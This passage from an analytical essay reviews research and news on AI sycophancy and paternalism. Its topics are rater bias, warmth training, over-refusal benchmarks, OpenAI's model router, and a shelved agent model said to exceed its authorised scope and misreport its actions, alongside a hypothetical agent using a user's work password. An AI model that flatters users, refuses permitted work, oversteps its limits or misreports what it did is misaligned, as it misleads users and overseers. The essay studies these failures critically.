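| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF reasonably well, so some of the preference that Sharma and colleagues found may have been for agreeing with users who were right. But the conclusion fits Chatbot Arena poorly, since the largest figure in the table there is for moral claims that did not deserve agreement.

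The difference between those two datasets may come from who judged the answers. HH-RLHF's raters were crowdworkers playing the part of a user, while Chatbot Arena's voters were actual users. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjectured that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own questions, and the bottom row of the table fits that conjecture. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison isn't a proper test.

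A weak preference can also have a strong effect. In Shapira and colleagues' account of training, the outcome depends on the gap in reward multiplied by β, the setting that controls how far rewards can move the model. Suppose a model endorses a mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the mistake only a fifth of a point above the correction. With β at 10, training would raise the rate to 65%, the same rate that a gap of a full point would produce with β at 2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model might learn to agree with everyone if most users in its training data happen to be right. They could not check this because they did not train any models on the three datasets.

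Raters can also reward a false answer without being flattered by it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote a persuasive answer endorsing each one. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored that answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions and had no internet access, so when they chose the wrong answer, they had probably found it convincing.

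The effect of training on such preferences was mixed. When Sharma and colleagues had the same preference model pick the best of up to 32 answers, the assistant became less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or misattribute poems. During the actual reinforcement learning of Claude 2, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback. It was somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training probably contributed too. Shapira and colleagues later found that agreement with users' mistakes became more common after RLHF. Their comparison is better evidence that approval matters, but it doesn't show that approval is the only cause.

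### Flattery without human raters

Developers now often replace human raters with an AI model that grades answers against a written list of criteria. This removes the human raters' preference for being agreed with, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the criteria can reintroduce a bias toward agreement. They had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

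They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that emphasised either one of 20 desirable qualities or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained for the desirable qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap had been only 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. By the end, training for each of the 20 qualities led to more inappropriate agreement than training for its opposite, and supportiveness produced the largest gap, at 6 points.

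Three percentage points is a modest effect, and the researchers had picked qualities that were likely to produce it. When they picked 20 at random, some made the model more sycophantic and others less. The experiment still shows that a developer can train a model to flatter people without asking anyone whether they liked the answers, just by using a description of kindness that leaves out telling people they are wrong.

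In the best-known case, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that was so sycophantic that the company rolled it back and published a post-mortem. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, OpenAI acknowledged that some versions of the model had been "overly flattering or agreeable" and said it was building more guardrails for honesty. The episode shows that a single update can make a widely used model noticeably more sycophantic, and that the developer can reverse it. Because an update can change many things at once, the rollback alone does not show that approval caused the sycophancy, though it resembles the before-and-after comparison that researchers want.

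Companies could settle much of this from their own records. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former officials of American consumer-protection agencies say they would ask developers whether they have compared how flattering and unflattering versions of a model affect subscriptions, how they keep measures of accuracy separate from measures of user satisfaction, and whether executives' pay depends on user growth. The answers would reveal something close to δ, the value to a company of keeping a customer relative to giving her the best advice.

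### What users like

Flattery can help keep customers because people tend to like it. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the users described deception or illegal conduct. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a quarrel and repair the relationship.

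An earlier version of the study, from October 2025, gives more detail about how often models sided with users. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be at fault in all 2,000 cases, but the models, on average, told the writer that he or she was not at fault in 51% of them.

This finding is only about agreement. It compares models with Reddit readers, who have their own norms, and doesn't show that the models had a better answer available. A model might be just as lenient with the other party to the quarrel, in which case it would be lenient in general rather than pandering to the user. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same story as told by the other party.

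The evidence for effects on users is stronger, because Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot afterwards rated themselves more in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to make amends, by about half a point. In another experiment, with 804 people and invented disputes, the effects were about 2 points and 1.5 points. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's perspective, which may partly explain the effects. The experiments measured whether people intended to make amends, so the effect on their actual behavior is unknown.

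Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They gave these ratings right after reading the answers, before they could find out whether the advice had ended a friendship. Maskin and Tirole's q, the probability that evaluators learn how a decision turned out before they judge it, was therefore zero, as it roughly is in ordinary RLHF. Training a model on such ratings would push it towards flattery.

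Conlon and Schwardmann's participants showed no preference for greater sycophancy, so not everyone prefers it. Their study was about decisions, which people presumably want to make well. In a quarrel, however, people often want to hear that they were right, and a sycophantic model gives them that.

### Whether noticing helps

A user who suspects a chatbot of flattery may still be misled by it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* cites reporting that Eugene Torres, an American accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025 and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The transcripts show that his delusion continued even after he came to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy.

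Kartik Chandra and his colleagues built a model to find out whether a perfectly rational person would do better than Torres. Their simulated user wants to know whether something is true, for example whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure. In each round she states an opinion, and the surer she is of a view, the more often she states it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one of them. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

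An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one says whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of *s*, the probability that a given reply is sycophantic, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false.

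Suppose first that she takes every reply to be impartial. Each report then multiplies the odds she gives to the side it supports by 1.5, because evidence is one and a half times as likely to point towards the truth as away from it. One misleading report takes her from 50% to 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous. This makes her more likely to say that they are dangerous, and if she does, a sycophantic chatbot will give her another reason to think so. Once she has received twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones, she is over 99% sure. If every reply is sycophantic, she becomes sure of the falsehood in half of all conversations and, by the same process, sure of the truth in the rest. Even at an *s* of 0.1, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

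A chatbot that can't invent things can still pander by choosing which true evidence to report. The researchers also simulated a sycophant of this kind, which picked one of two true pieces of evidence. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one piece supports her, in which case the chatbot reports it. An impartial chatbot would support her 40% of the time. When she says that vaccines are safe, the truthful sycophant supports her 84% of the time, compared with 60% for an impartial chatbot.

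At 50% confidence these two effects cancel out, and she hears as much accurate evidence as she would from an impartial chatbot. But once her belief in the truth drops below about 29%, she states the false view so often that most of the evidence she hears is misleading, and on average she moves further from the truth. If she starts at 50%, hearing three more misleading reports than accurate ones is enough to push her below that threshold, even though every report is true. These figures assume that every reply is sycophantic. In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to the truth made false certainty less common, but false certainty still increased with *s*.

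The other remedy is to warn the user. In this version she knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it is being sycophantic. The warning helped a great deal at every level of *s*, and she easily caught a chatbot that was sycophantic more than about half the time. But when *s* was between 0.1 and 0.5, she still became certain of something false significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, because the chatbot was usually honest and she trusted it enough to be misled.

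When the remedies were combined, so that the user had been warned and the sycophant was truthful, the sycophant did more harm than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. The Vanderbilt audit found a similar pattern in ChatGPT's hedged answers about the 2020 election, which typically began with the populist's concerns before reporting that there was no evidence.

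The researchers describe their rational user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. But she is worse off than real people in one respect, because the chatbot is her only source of evidence. A real user can interrupt the process by asking a doctor or a sister, or by closing the chat. The model is therefore most worrying for someone like Torres, who had stopped talking to his family.

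## Whose judgment an AI applies when it overrides a user

Eugene Torres would probably have been better off if his chatbot had contradicted him. But an assistant that sets a user's view aside has to act on some other view, and it matters whose. It could be the view the user would reach with better information, which is what a good trustee tries to act on. It could also be an opinion the model acquired in training, or a rule the developer wrote to avoid lawsuits.

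### A hundred invented voters

Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT compared AI delegates with AI trustees in *From Delegates to Trustees*, published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Four models then voted on each person's behalf on 15 issues. Ten were contested, such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. On the other five, the researchers judged that experts largely agree: school vaccination, carbon emissions, genetically modified food, fluoride in water and free trade. Each issue appeared in two opposite wordings, so a model that always voted yes would contradict itself.

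Each model answered in three ways. With no biography, it gave its default stance on whether the policy would benefit society. As a delegate, it predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each outcome would be for the person, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a formula turned these scores into a vote.

The researchers used two versions of the formula. In the five-year version, the model scores six successive five-year periods, and the value of a yes vote is

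U(yes) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅,

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for years 25 to 30. The same sum gives the value of a no vote, and the trustee votes yes if U(yes) is higher. When α is 1, every period counts equally, and when it is 0, only the first five years count. Suppose a policy would leave a man 10 points worse off for ten years and 10 points better off for the next twenty. The trustee would vote for it only if α were above about 0.79.

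In the two-score version, the model gives one score for the short term and one for the long term, and

U(yes) = αu(short) + (1 − α)u(long).

Here α is the weight on the short term, so a high α makes the trustee short-sighted. In the five-year version, a high α makes the trustee far-sighted. Maria is an invented Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. Claude scored universal healthcare at 55 for her in the short term and 70 in the long term, and its absence at 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. Under the formula, the trustee votes for universal healthcare on her behalf whenever α is below 0.5. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote no.

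Fulay and colleagues averaged the two versions and treated an α of 1 as the long-term end of the scale. They presumably reversed the two-score version first, since otherwise they would have mixed far-sighted votes with short-sighted ones, but they do not explain this step.

### Whose views changed

The table shows how often the models' votes on contested policies matched their own default stance. The trustee figures use a heavy weight on the long term, and the figures for groups of profiles are averages across the four models.

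| | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The models' defaults on these policies leaned liberal, so as trustees they mostly moved conservative profiles to the left. Weighted by number of profiles, Republican profiles account for slightly more than all of the average increase, because Democratic profiles moved a little the other way. The biographies still mattered, since a model that ignored them would have chosen its default for every profile. But the gap between Republican and Democratic profiles shrank from 73 percentage points to 24.

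Fulay and colleagues call this bias, but the trustee prompts asked what would benefit the person, and people don't vote only for their own benefit. Margaret Thompson, another invented Republican, is in poor health and helps support her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a universal pension because she believes in self-reliance. When it scored her welfare instead, it gave her 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term with the pension, and 50 and 40 without it. Those scores produce a yes vote at every value of α, so her vote changed because GPT-4o was asked what would make her better off instead of how she would vote, not because of the longer time horizon.

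Four of the ten contested policies would offer money or services that people on low incomes are likely to need. A model that accurately estimated these people's material interests might well move them towards a higher minimum wage or free healthcare, whatever its own opinion.

Immigration is harder to explain in this way. GPT-4o supported more immigration in 66% of its votes as a delegate and 98% as a trustee. It was consistent, also opposing limits on immigration in 70% of its votes as a delegate and 93% as a trustee. A hundred people with different jobs and incomes are unlikely to all gain personally from more immigration. GPT-4o supports more immigration by default, and that opinion most likely shaped its estimates of what was good for them.

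Several prompts told the models to consider financial, social and professional effects, but none mentioned moral convictions. A voter who opposes abortion because she thinks it is killing may not benefit personally from a stricter law. Claude did mention Maria's political values when it scored her welfare, but the prompts did not require this. Gabriel's distinction between a person's interests and her values fits this problem well.

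On the five issues where experts agree, trustee prompts usually brought the votes closer to expert opinion. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% for Republican profiles and from 79% to 88% for people on low incomes.

The models' defaults on these five issues already matched expert opinion, except that Claude Sonnet said no to both wordings of the GM food question. The trustees' votes may therefore have moved towards the experts only because they moved towards the defaults. If so, the same tendency produced the good result on technical questions and the bad one on questions of value, and a trustee would not help on a question that its model had wrong. To tell whether trustees help with technical questions or only follow their models' defaults, researchers would need issues on which a model's default conflicts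 with good evidence.

As trustees, smaller models sometimes voted for opposing policies. GPT-4o mini voted to keep tariffs low every time and to raise them 97% of the time, while Claude Haiku voted to allow GM food every time and to ban it 86% of the time. Fulay and colleagues suspect GPT-4o mini is not capable enough to give reliable scores. In both pairs of models, the larger one differed more between its two roles on contested policies, though two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

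### Why invented voters are not enough

The biggest weakness is that the voters are fictional, so nobody can check what they want. The 19% figure for Republicans might reflect conservatives' real opinions or a model's stereotype of them. The predictions for independents are also suspect, since the models had them agreeing with liberal-leaning defaults 78% of the time, much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. If the delegate votes exaggerate how far apart people are, part of the shift between delegate and trustee votes is an artefact. The voters' later views can't be checked either, so nobody can find out whether Margaret would be glad of her pension in ten years.

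The models are also old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and newer models may have different defaults or separate those defaults more clearly from their estimates of other people's welfare. No replication with newer models or real voters appears to have been published by October 2026. The nearest later work is *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on AI stand-ins for citizens. It found that they can improve estimates of a whole population's preferences when only a small sample has answered, but that they represent some citizens much more accurately than others. That supports the worry about uneven treatment, but these stand-ins act as delegates.

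A good replication would ask real people to vote, let an AI trustee vote for them, and then show them its reasons. If Republicans changed their minds after reading the case for the pension, the trustee's vote would be close to their informed preferences; if not, it would reflect the model's preferences instead. Fulay and colleagues suggest testing whether people endorse trustee reasoning once they know the trade-offs, and think a system that acts as a trustee should disclose this openly.

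Until someone runs that study, the experiment mainly shows how sincere paternalism could go wrong. The model follows an instruction to look after a voter's interests and fills in the details from its training. Unlike a president who gambles on fake leadership, it gains nothing by departing from her opinion. If millions of people used the same trustee, its developer would have the concentrated influence over their decisions that supporters of obedience fear, even without ever trying to influence a vote.

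### What counts as a refusal

Developers also override users deliberately, through rules about what a model may answer. Researchers usually measure excessive refusals by asking harmless questions that sound dangerous and counting how often the model declines. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a typical procedure that uses 962 prompts from the OR-Bench test and 214 from the XSTest test. A second model classifies each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count toward the total.

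Leading models now do well on the older tests of whether they refuse harmless prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports sending six models thousands of prompts from such tests, and describes the classic ones as close to saturated, meaning they have little left to detect. Critics who say that AI systems constantly refuse innocent questions are therefore probably out of date about familiar kinds of question. The scores are weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, since developers have had years to train against the published examples.

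A low refusal rate isn't good in itself, because a model that answered every request would also help people make weapons. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, argues that refusal rate alone ranks leading models wrongly. As a check, it added 15 requests that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time, and put each one to every model five times. It also counts a response as a refusal if the AI company's own filter blocked it. Some refusals may therefore come from a program outside the model, and a biologist who gets an empty reply can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the response.

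Such filters may explain why users still complain. According to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), Google updated its Gemini app in late August 2026, and users then found that it refused harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The app's rating reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in later reviews. This is weak evidence, because the site exists to document AI's failings, satisfied users seldom write in, and a rating can fall for many reasons. Still, the complaints are consistent with the test results, because researchers usually send a model one question at a time, while an app can add its own filters.

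A model can also dilute an answer instead of refusing. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that it trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, which may mean giving "a partial or high-level answer". A partial answer is plainly better than a refusal when the request is about explosives. But if someone needs to know how much of a medicine she can safely take, a general paragraph about following the label may be no more useful than a refusal, even though a test could score it as an answer.

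Researchers count all over-refusals together, but whether one is paternalistic depends on whom the rule protects. A rule against giving drug doses is meant to protect the user, and a rule about pathogens everyone else. When an app refuses to write a love scene for an adult's novel, it is hard to name anyone who benefits except a company trying to avoid bad publicity.

### The router

A dispute at OpenAI in 2025 shows how hard it is to separate these motives even when the company explains itself. ChatGPT's paying users could choose among several models, and many preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5, which they found cold. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through a problem before it answers, "regardless of which model a person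 first selected". Its example was a conversation showing signs of acute distress.

OpenAI justified the plan by saying that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. It also said that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. The blogger Manton Reece (2025) welcomed the plan on the day it appeared and wished OpenAI had done this sooner.

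Many users were angrier once the change reached them. On 27 September a pseudonymous user, Lex, reported in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that usage data showed ChatGPT secretly passing messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The Decoder reported that the analysis found this happening with harmless emotional or personal messages and with questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a router. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said it might switch models for individual messages when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

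Sensitive and emotional topics include far more than acute distress. A woman describing her father's funeral, for example, may be in no danger.

Subscribers objected that they were paying for one model and getting another. Nield quotes one user in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*: "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance." Nield noted that nobody could turn the router off, and compared it to watching television with the parental controls locked on. On OpenAI's forum, a subscriber complained in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that the stricter model was disrupting existing projects. These users had asked for a particular model and OpenAI had set that choice aside, so the router overrode them even when the substitute gave a better answer.

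In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Clinicians compared an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses. These are large improvements, although OpenAI chose the cases and defined what counted as desirable. The clinicians also often disagreed about what a good reply was, giving the same judgment only 71% to 77% of the time.

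In the same post, OpenAI reports an automated test on more than 1,000 hard conversations about problems such as psychosis and mania. The updated GPT-5 scored 92%, and the previous GPT-5 scored 27%. OpenAI began routing people to the special safety model before the update. That model may have done much better than the ordinary GPT-5 of the time, but OpenAI's figures do not show how well it did.

### False alarms

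False alarms are unavoidable when emergencies are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If a detector caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages, then in a million messages it would catch 450 of the 500 that contain such signs. It would also flag nearly 10,000 others, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. OpenAI makes the same general point about its own detection system in a footnote, and says it has to tolerate some false positives.

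Such a detector could still be worth having. A false alarm usually means a stiffer reply to one message, while a missed warning could contribute to a death. If the detector prevented even a few deaths, most people would accept thousands of stiffer replies. This is a strong argument for acting on signs of acute distress, but it weakens as the detector covers more kinds of messages, because much less is at risk if ChatGPT lets GPT-4o answer a question about a funeral.

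OpenAI could show how well the router struck this balance by publishing how often it moved ordinary messages, but the October post does not give that figure. The new tests OpenAI introduced with the updated model, which cover conversations about emotional reliance and mental health, check for disallowed content, so they detect only too little caution. A developer that measures only that error will tend to leave excessive caution uncorrected.

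### Care or liability

OpenAI's stated purpose was to protect the people whose choice of model it overrode, which is paternalism in the strict sense. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* connects the router with American lawsuits, including one alleging that ChatGPT had assisted a teenager's suicide and offered to help with a note. OpenAI therefore also had reasons of its own, since any company facing such a case would want to make another one less likely.

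OpenAI's concern can still be sincere. Liability exists partly to give companies a reason to protect people, and in a real emergency OpenAI and the user's family want the same thing. Their interests diverge in ordinary cases, because a family can sue over a death, but nobody sues when a chatbot treats someone who wrote a poem about grief as if they were in crisis. Huber and Gordon blamed a similar imbalance for the harsher sentences that Pennsylvania's judges gave before elections. Even a well-meaning company in this position will tend to override its users more than is good for them.

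Some details of the router are better explained by OpenAI protecting itself than by care for users. Questions about a chatbot's awareness don't suggest that the person asking is in distress, though they sometimes accompany the unhealthy attachment that OpenAI was also trying to reduce. The Decoder mentioned another apparent route for requests that might be illegal, which concerns other people or the company more than the user's welfare. Some subscribers suspected that OpenAI was giving them inferior models. Doing so to save money would be a clearly self-serving override, but their complaints contain no evidence about costs.

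The missing off switch is less revealing than the missing notice, because people in a manic episode might be the first to use such a switch. The missing notice is harder to defend. OpenAI may have feared that telling people in distress that a system had flagged them would make things worse, and it had announced its plan for such cases in advance. But it could have labeled each reply with the name of the model that wrote it, without mentioning distress, so that users knew when to object. A company has more reason to leave out such a label if it mainly wants to avoid complaints than if it expects users to approve of its reasons.

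Routing people in acute distress looks like sincere paternalism, and there is a good case for it. Routing in the wider category was probably motivated by both care and caution about lawsuits. OpenAI's internal records would be better evidence of how much each mattered than its posts are.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o ended that dispute, but OpenAI still has to guess who its users are and what state they are in. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reports that some adults complained that an age-prediction system introduced in January 2026 took them for teenagers. In March OpenAI postponed a mode with fewer restrictions for adults, but repeated its belief in "treating adults like adults". A man whom the system mistakes for a 15-year-old suffers from an inaccurate estimate, and OpenAI may have no paternalistic view of him. OpenAI now also lets a model keep short, temporary notes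 about earlier warning signs, for use in serious cases. Better context should reduce mistakes of both kinds, but it also means that what a user writes one day can affect how ChatGPT answers her on another.

### Agents that go too far

In all these cases a system does less than the user asked, or something different. An agent can also override someone by doing more than they asked. Suppose a woman asks an agent to cancel a duplicate hotel booking, and the hotel's website rejects her login. The agent could stop and tell her, or it could search her e-mail for a password she uses at work and use that to cancel the booking. She would then get the result she asked for by a method she would probably have forbidden. A minister makes the same mistake if he builds a road that Parliament voted for with money it never granted.

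OpenAI gave behaviour of this general kind as a reason for not releasing a model. On 28 September 2026 it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised without checking back for instructions, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on how it reported its work to users.

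The public evidence consists of press accounts, first in the Wall Street Journal, of OpenAI's own tests. The accounts include no figures for how often this happened or how serious it was. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, so its decision not to is some evidence that it took the problem seriously.

An agent that goes beyond its authorised scope pursues the user's goal but substitutes its own judgment about which means are acceptable. This is not paternalism, because the agent isn't protecting the user from her own wishes, and it doesn't obviously serve the developer either. An agent can therefore override a user while pursuing the goal she set, which is another reason to define obedience carefully. The agent with the work password is obedient only in the sense that it completes the task, since it does not respect the task's limits.

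Those limits are hard to train because agents also often give up too easily. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. An agent that stopped at every rejected login would be little use. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain told the Journal that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

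The reports do not explain why GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at this, and OpenAI plans to investigate. The cause may be the same kind of reward that produces sycophancy. If raters see that the booking was cancelled but not that the agent used a password to do it, they will prefer the agent that went too far to the one that stopped and asked. Showing raters the steps as well as the result would then be the remedy, but it works only if the agent describes its steps accurately. The agent's inaccurate reports are therefore at least as worrying as its overreach. A woman who learns only that the duplicate booking is gone has no reason to tell the agent not to use her work password.

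## Whether reducing one failure increases the other

The router switched some ChatGPT users from the model they had chosen to a more cautious one. If pandering and override were opposite ends of one scale, every remedy for flattery would increase override, and a developer could only decide how much of each failure to accept.

Reducing one failure increases the other if a model can't tell good objections from bad ones. Suppose users object to 100 of its answers and are right half the time. If the model accepts 70% of objections, whether good or bad, it wrongly accepts 35 bad ones and wrongly rejects 15 good ones. If its developer trains it to accept only 30%, it accepts 15 bad ones and rejects 35 good ones, so it still makes 50 mistakes. But a model that accepts 80% of the good objections and 20% of the bad ones makes only 20 mistakes, ten of each kind. The trade-off is less severe when the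 model is better at telling whether the user is right.

Most of the evidence concerns models that reject good objections. This is a mistake about a fact rather than an override of anyone's wishes, but it is the closest counterpart that researchers can score on questions with known answers.

Training a model to avoid only one kind of mistake seems to produce the other. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal trained language models on arguments with other models. Training a model only to resist bad arguments made it poor at accepting good ones, and the reverse was also true. Models trained on both kinds did best on a mixture of the two. People may argue differently from language models, but the result suggests that a developer who rewards only firmness will get a stubborn model.

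### Warmth and agreement

The best-known evidence for a trade-off comes from training models to be warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took chatbot replies from real conversations and rewrote them in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models on these replies, then tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

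The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. If the user also expressed an emotion, the increase was 12.1 points. Sadness widened the gap between warm and original models more than any other cue, so the warm models were least reliable with people who might need them most. (The abstract puts the increase at 10 to 30 points, which probably describes the worse conditions.)

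This is good evidence that training a model to be friendly can also make it agree more with users, even when nobody intends the training examples to show agreement. It is much weaker evidence that a less agreeable model must be more overbearing. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same replies in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral, and trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models had become more agreeable about facts, but they still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did.

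However, the users in these tests stated only false beliefs. A model that ignored users' beliefs would have scored well, so the results don't show whether the cold models would take a user's correct belief into account.

A company can also instruct a model to be warm instead of training it to be. In an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two models instructed this way showed a similar but smaller and less consistent effect, though errors still rose by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs. A developer might therefore do less damage by letting people request a warm tone than by training warmth into the model for everyone.

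### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced the same problem in public. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, whose sycophantic update it had rolled back that April. Many users who found GPT-5 cold protested that they had lost something they relied on. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On 15 August it announced that it had made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

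The protest doesn't show that the two failures lie on a single scale. Users felt overridden after OpenAI tried to reduce flattery, but OpenAI had changed several things at once. The new model was meant to flatter users less, it wrote in a plainer style, and users hadn't chosen it. Only the removal of their choice was an override, and OpenAI could have avoided it by keeping GPT-4o available.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI was pandering when it brought back GPT-4o, because users got the same choice of models whatever its motive. If OpenAI thought adults were entitled to pick their own chatbot, it was acting like Cruger's honest delegate. It was pandering if it thought GPT-4o was bad for some of them and restored it to keep their subscriptions.

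GPT-5 may not have become much less flattering. OpenAI reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of personal advice. Users can evidently find a model cold even when it still takes their side.

### Agreement and praise inside a model

A model can sound cold and still take the user's side if praise and agreement depend on different internal processes. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for such a difference in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The researchers compared these lists when the model agreed with a false claim, agreed with a true one, and praised the user. They used arithmetic problems, such as 18 − 12, and simple factual questions that the model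 answered correctly when asked neutrally, then had the user claim a right or wrong answer.

For each behaviour, they averaged the lists of numbers from examples that showed it, then subtracted the average for examples that didn't. This gave them a direction they could add, in varying amounts, to the model's numbers while it answered. If all three behaviours came from one general tendency to please, adding any one of these directions should have changed all three.

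In the early layers of the main model, Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost the same, with a similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout.

The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in how often each behaviour occurred when the researchers pushed each model along that behaviour's direction. The largest change in either of the other two behaviours is in brackets.

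| Model | False agreement | True agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The side effects were small, except when the researchers pushed Llama towards praise. A developer could therefore remove compliments from a model, or add phrases like "Good question", without much changing how often it accepts users' mistakes. This makes OpenAI's claim about the warmer GPT-5 plausible but doesn't show that it is true.

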